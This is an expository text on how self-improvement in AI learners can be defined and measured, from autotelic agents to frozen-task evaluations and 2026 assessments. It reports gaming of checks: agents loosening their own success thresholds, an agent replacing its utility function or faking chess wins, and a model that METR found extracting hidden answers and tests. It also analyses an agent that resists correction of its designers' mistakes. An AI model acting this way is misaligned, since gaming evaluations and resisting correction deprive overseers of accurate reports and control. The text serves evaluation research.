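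Schaul proposes many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, instead of one judge for everything. No game has to match the observer's aims exactly if a higher-level critic can drop the games that do harm overall, perhaps after the agent has played them for a while. Each score can then be less precise, but alignment depends on the critic. He considers it an open question whether a measure such as learning progress could keep the games varied and aligned if the agent also invents them.

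His conditions therefore include much of what the sceptic says is missing. Feedback that matches the observer's assessment contains information about the evaluation distribution, and in a closed system someone has to supply that information at the start. "Any desired capability" is also too broad. No closed system could have reliable feedback about coin flips it has not observed, and no program can solve the halting problem in general.

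*On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that models that train to match their own output without a lasting outside signal will collapse, meaning that their output loses variety and drifts away from the data they first learned from. The theorem prover learns from a proof checker rather than merely imitating itself, so this result does not show that it must collapse.

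### What each bound limits

The bounds that apply to the pair concern different quantities, and only some of them concern its score.

| Bound | What it limits | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| No free lunch | Average score over all problems | The problems are unstructured, and practice does not query them |
| Kolmogorov complexity | Length of the shortest description of the system's state | The system is closed and deterministic |
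| Halting problem | Size up to which a program can decide whether every program stops | Always |
| Saturation | Total improvement in quality | Quality has a fixed maximum |
| Finite size | Best score that any version of the learner can reach | The learner has a fixed size, and the evaluation distribution is fixed |

The last bound holds because a learner of fixed size, like PowerPlay's solver, has finitely many versions, and at least one of them has the highest J(A, μ). No generator can raise that maximum while the learner's size and μ stay the same. Schaul notes that making more of an agent's structure modifiable can raise its upper limit, because the agent could always leave the newly modifiable parts unchanged.

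Adding more agents can raise the average score even if it does not raise the best result on any one task. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues define an agent's ceiling as its highest quality on any single task, and prove that picking the best of several agents' answers reaches exactly the ceiling of the best agent. If two agents each solve a different half of the tasks, each averages 0.5 alone, but together they average 1 if a checker can pick the right answers. In the paper's tests, the agents failed on many of the same tasks, and a majority of the 30 runs failed on 23 of the 55 tasks.

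The finite maximum also can't be used to predict how close a learner will get to it. POET's kneeling robot had the same possible settings as the upright one, including those that produced the upright gait. It did not find them through more practice on flat ground, but it did after training on a different course.

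## Whether progress toward self-chosen goals is self-improvement

In POET, a program chose the obstacle courses that walkers trained on, but the reward for moving forward never changed. Some agents choose their own goals, and a few also learn how to judge whether they have reached them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) calls agents that generate and pursue their own goals autotelic. Such an agent may reach more of its goals every day, but if it also controls the standard for success, it can do this by lowering that standard.

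### How an agent chooses and scores a goal

Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, g = (z, R), where z is a compact description of the goal that the agent's policy receives as input, and R is a function that scores progress towards the goal.

| Kind of goal | Description, z | Score, R |
|---|---|---|
| One of several objectives | The number of the objective | A separate reward function for each |
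| A target state | For example, the coordinates where a block should end up | 1 if the block is within a distance ε of the target, otherwise 0 |
| A condition | A sentence such as "grow any blue object" | 1 if the sentence is true, otherwise 0 |
| A balance of objectives | A weight for each objective | The weighted sum of their rewards |

Each round of training has four steps.

1. The agent observes its surroundings and samples a goal.
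2. It acts, with z as a guide, and stores what happened.
3. It relabels some stored attempts with goals that they happened to reach. A robot that aimed for the left corner and pushed the block into the right one has recorded a good example of how to reach the right corner.
4. It scores the attempts with R and updates its policy. It may also update its descriptions, its scoring function and its rule for sampling goals.

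Rules for sampling goals resemble the curricula of earlier sections. Some favour goals of medium difficulty, and others favour goals unlike those the agent has already reached. Colas and colleagues describe one rule that gives each goal the value (1 − SR) × LP, where SR is the current success rate and LP is the size of its recent change, up or down.

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Current success rate | Value |
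|---|---|---|---|
| A, which the agent is learning | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| B, which it has mastered | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, which it is forgetting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| D, which is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent therefore goes back to C first and ignores B and D.

In the simplest autotelic agents, people supply the goal descriptions, the range of valid goals and the scoring functions, and the agent only picks among the goals. More advanced agents learn some of these parts. In one family of methods, a second network predicts which goal the agent was pursuing from the state it reached, and the agent earns reward when the prediction is right. This teaches the agent to behave in distinguishable ways, but it could earn as much reward by lying down in ten different places as by learning ten useful skills.

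### How a lower standard raises the score

Suppose a robot tries ten times to push a block to a target and misses by 0.5, 0.8, 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5, 4, 4.8, 6 and 9 centimetres. The same ten attempts give a success rate of 20% if ε is 1 centimetre and 80% if ε is 5 centimetres. If the agent learns its own scoring function, any update that makes the function more lenient will raise the success rate in this way, whether or not the agent is trying to make it more lenient.

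A preference for learning progress does not prevent this. The jump from 20% to 80% looks like rapid progress, so the sampling rule would send the agent back to this goal.

If an agent relabels every attempt so that the state it reached counts as the goal, its success rate is 100% from the start. This does no harm in training, because the policy does learn how to reach those states, but it makes the success rate worthless as a measure of ability.

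### Agents that can rewrite their own utility function

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, studied when an agent would want to lower its standard. In their model, each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of its utility function for the next step. A utility function gives each history of actions and observations a value from 0 to 1. The agent maximises the discounted sum of these values, with the value t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, so the sum can be at most 1/(1 − γ).

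Their example is a chess program that sends its moves as text and earns reward for winning. A bug in the text interface lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, ordinary play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and the program would earn 0.1 per step by the original utility function after replacing it. Whether the program sends the command depends on how it evaluates its future.

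| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects its future actions to follow | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent replaces its utility function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to replacing its own, so it might do so by accident. The realistic agent keeps its utility function because it foresees that its later self would otherwise play badly, and it counts this as a loss.

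*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent would keep its utility function if it made changes only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues later proved that even if a realistic agent breaks ties arbitrarily, every policy it adopts is still optimal under the original utility function in the situations that arise.

They measure all three agents by the original utility function, so they call the realistic agent's good performance nearly tautological. Under the theorem, the realistic agent will not change its utility function, but it might still cheat by changing the chess software to report wins that never happened.

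The realistic agent resists every change to its utility function, so it will not lower its own standard, but it will also resist corrections of its designers' mistakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that if learning what people value would change the function, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns.

### A standard the agent does not control

The simplest reply is that improvement needs a standard outside the agent. Schaul's definition uses such a standard, since its observer stands outside the closed system. This works well for the robot, because an observer can measure the distance and see that the block lands no closer to the target than before.

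A castaway who learns to make fire has surely improved, though, even with nobody else there to judge. The test is whether the wood burns. The reply is therefore better put in terms of control. The standard must be one that the learner cannot change, but it need not belong to another person.

Asking which parts of the scoring the training process can alter is more useful than arguing about where the agent ends. At the start of each episode, Agent57, a program that plays Atari games, picks a number that balances the game's reward against a reward for exploring. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if one counts whatever picks this number as part of the agent. The code is the same either way, and the training process cannot alter the game's score.

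This reply cannot show that a standard is worth meeting, because a rule that rewards a robot for falling over would also be beyond the robot's control.

### Keeping every old ability

If the difficulty is choosing a standard, perhaps a partial one is enough. PowerPlay's acceptance test requires an agent to keep every ability it had and add another. Judges can agree that such an agent has not got worse without deciding how much chess is worth compared with cooking.

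Unfortunately, this rule orders few pairs of agents. Suppose each of n tasks is simply solved or unsolved, and two agents each solve a random half of them, independently. One agent's solved tasks include all of the other's with probability

2 · (3/4)ⁿ − (1/2)ⁿ,

which is about 11% for ten tasks and about one in a million for 50. Successive versions of one learner have much more in common than two random agents, so the rule will apply to them more often. But a single lost task is enough to make two versions incomparable, and Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, notes that a successor can easily gain one task while losing another.

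The rule can also be both too strict and too lenient. Under it, a surgeon who has forgotten her school Latin does not count as having improved, but a program that has memorised one more arbitrary number does. The rule works best as a sufficient condition, because there is little to dispute when a learner meets it and somebody wants the added ability.

### Whose weights count

Comparing other pairs of agents requires weighting their abilities, and people weigh abilities differently. On a third view, improvement is always relative to an observer, and two observers can disagree without either being wrong, as they could about the forgetful learner in the first section. Hughes and colleagues similarly define open-endedness relative to an observer.

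Colas and colleagues partly support this view when they discuss how to test autotelic agents. Since nobody can list in advance what such an agent will learn, they argue that people should interact with it, look for its areas of expertise and judge how wide and deep its abilities are. They accept that these judgements are subjective and recommend adding more objective measures, such as success on goals the experimenter kept out of training, though even those goals reflect what the experimenter considers relevant.

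A judge who looks for an agent's strengths will always find some, and so may mistake a decline for an improvement. Suppose a learner's success rate falls from 0.9 to 0.1 on task type A and from 0.5 to 0.1 on B, but rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on C. Most people would call this a collapse, but an observer who puts more than about 86% of the weight on C and splits the rest equally between A and B must call it an improvement. Whenever at least one success rate rises, the weighted average also rises under some set of weights.

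If any observer's weights are acceptable, almost any change counts as an improvement, and the agent could even be its own observer. The view is useful only if the observer states the weights before seeing the results. Observers may still disagree about whether the agent improved, but each will have set a standard that the agent could have failed to meet.

### When the standard itself gets better

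Fixing the standard in advance seems to rule out revising it, which people do all the time. Before thermometers, people judged heat by touch, but the same lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cold to one that has been in a hot bath. Thermometers replaced touch as the standard, although their makers had only touch and similar evidence to start from.

Replacing touch with thermometers was an improvement, not just a change, for reasons that someone who trusted touch could accept. The new standard matched touch in clear cases, such as ice and boiling water. It also explained why touch was wrong in other cases, since the hand responds to the difference between its own temperature and the water's. Its distinctions were finer and were consistent across separate instruments. Raising the robot's ε from 1 to 5 centimetres has none of these features. It doesn't explain any earlier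 mistake, and it removes a distinction.

A person's values are a harder case, because they can't be checked with an instrument. In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard gives the example of a student who takes a class to learn to appreciate classical music. The student cannot fully justify the effort by what she values now, because she does not yet care for the music in the way she hopes to, but she is not changing at random. Callard calls her reason proleptic, meaning that it rests on a value she grasps only in part and expects to grasp better. The student regards her present taste as incomplete, and the taste she is working towards is the standard for her progress.

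A student who takes a music class because she wants to hear more in the music is doing something that Everitt and colleagues' three agents cannot do. The realistic agent would refuse the class if it changed what the agent valued, and the hedonistic agent would take a pill that made all sounds delightful. The student can find out halfway through the class that she is failing to hear more in the music.

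But the later self's approval proves little. Somebody who joins a cult may also feel that her old values were shallow and her new ones are deeper, and the chess program with a utility of 1 would give its new standard the highest score. We need other evidence, like the evidence that favoured the thermometer. A trained listener can tell two performances apart without knowing who is playing, can explain to a beginner what to listen for, and still enjoys much of what she enjoyed before. This shows that she has learned something as well as changed her mind, though it doesn't prove that classical music is worth the trouble.

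Sometimes an agent's behaviour and stated priorities change while its standard stays the same. For example, a program whose fixed aim is to do what its users want may revise its estimate of what they want. A realistic agent would have no reason to resist this revision, because better estimates serve the aim it already has.

In practice, claims that a machine has improved rarely need a settled theory of value. Evaluators can fix a standard the learner doesn't control, state whose standard it is, and look for losses as well as gains. Unlike people, programs can be saved, so old copies can also be tested if a better standard comes along later.

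### Testing every version on frozen tasks

The procedure has five steps.

1. Before training starts, people who do not control the learner choose a set of tasks, their weights and a rule for scoring them. They keep the tasks out of training.
2. They save a copy of the learner at regular intervals.
3. They run every saved copy on the whole set, with the same number of attempts, the same tools and the same computation. Testing only neighbouring versions would miss the circular progress that can occur in games.
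4. They compare the copies task by task to see what each has lost.
5. They repeat the test with a second set, which different people chose.

If the learner improves on both sets, the result depends less on one group's taste. If it improves on only one, it has improved for one purpose, and averaging the two results into a single claim would be misleading.

Step 4 needs many attempts at each task. Suppose two versions both have a success rate of 1/2 on each of 200 tasks and make ten attempts at each. By chance alone, the later version will score lower on about 82 of the tasks (41%), even though it is no worse at any of them.

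DeepMind's 2021 XLand project shows how to score a very broad set of tasks. XLand is a collection of simulated worlds in which players pursue goals such as being near an object or holding it. Some tasks offer much more reward than others, so the researchers divided each score by an estimate of the best that their trained agents could achieve. They compared agents at several percentiles of these normalised scores instead of by the average. They considered one agent better only if it was ahead at every percentile, so an agent could not make up for failing most tasks by excelling at a few.

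Percentiles do not record which tasks an agent can do, however. In this example the later version is ahead at every percentile.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Scores in order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 |
| Later version | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |

But it has lost most of its skill at task 5 and much of its skill at task 4. The best known score also has to stay fixed. If an agent earns 8 where the best is 10, its normalised score is 0.8. If a later agent earned 16, the first agent's score would drop to 0.5 without any change in its ability.

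Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the comparison round by fixing the quality of the work and measuring what it costs. For a stable panel of tasks with weights φ(q), capability at time t is

x(t) = Σ φ(q) · ln[c₀(q) / c_t(q)],

where c₀(q) is the lowest cost of completing task q at the start and c_t(q) is the cost at time t, both at the same prices. (Burtsev writes the sum as an integral.) This gives credit for doing the same work more cheaply, but it too can hide losses. If one task falls in cost from 100 to 25 while another of equal weight rises from 100 to 200, x still goes up by 0.35.

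A claim that the improvement is recursive needs a further test of whether the new version produces a better successor than the old version does. Lu argues that both should begin from the same starting state with the same resources and budget. The budget has to cover finding and checking changes, because a method that tries a thousand times as many changes will often find a better one. Lu also recommends testing on fresh tasks, to see whether the benefit transfers, and recording what got worse.

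Lu made such a comparison in an experiment where a learner had to identify a hidden rule by asking a teacher about 12 strings of 12 bits. Under the rule, the answer for a string depended on whether the sum of certain bits was odd or even. Every program had identified the whole rule after 12 questions, so Lu measured coverage, the share of inputs whose answers were already certain, averaged over the stages before the last answer. Some inputs were more common than others, and the common ones changed halfway through. One program kept revising its list of questions and accepted a revision whenever coverage rose on a sample of inputs.

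| Program | Average coverage after the change |
|---|---|
| Frozen list of questions | 0.094 |
| Search that restarts each time | 0.455 |
| Self-revising list | 0.497 |
| Greedy choice from the current sample | 0.532 |

Self-revision did much better than the frozen list, but the greedy method, which keeps nothing from one episode to the next, did better still while looking at sampled inputs 768 times per episode instead of 49,920. Before the change, the self-revising program was accepting revisions that raised its score on the sample, so its log would have recorded steady progress, but its true coverage was the same as the frozen program's.

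Lu's result shows why the test needs both a strong, low-compute alternative and a measure that the learner does not calculate for itself. The task is tiny and artificial, so the result does not show that self-revision is generally a poor method.

### Two measurements from 2026

Fixing the tasks does not settle whether a system has improved if people can still dispute how to score them. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a standing suite of software tasks. It reports results as a 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in others its intermediate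 submissions included code that revealed the hidden tests.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The model and the tasks are the same in all three rows, but the largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting cheating as success changes what it means to solve a task. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which changed the task distribution. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

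The usual rule seems the best of the three for most purposes, since someone who wants working software gains nothing from a program that has only found the answer key. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had been unable to cheat.

A frozen set can also run out of difficult tasks. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and scores on other benchmarks to conclude that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. This is the reason for having a second test set, though in this case OpenAI supplied the scores. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential material and says the review changed none of its conclusions.

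In the second case, a company measured its own progress. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the nonprofit Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without people). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the work and AL5 in none of it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* puts the AL4 share at under 1% in February, and Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts it at 1% in March.

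Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Even an honest company may give its own work too much credit where the records are ambiguous. If Anthropic applied AL4 more loosely in August than in February, part of the rise would come from the looser standard.

The work also changed. Suppose a company has 100 jobs and Claude leads one. If the company then gives Claude 34 extra jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, Claude leads 35 of 134, or 26%, without becoming more capable. Such extra work is plausible, since Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August. Better models probably also contributed to a rise this steep, but the index does not measure how much.

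To separate these effects with the frozen test, Anthropic could draw a fixed sample of jobs from February, have the February and August models attempt them with equal budgets, and ask outside raters to score the results without knowing which model produced them. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's.

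Outside review has already affected claims of this kind. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak because of its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.
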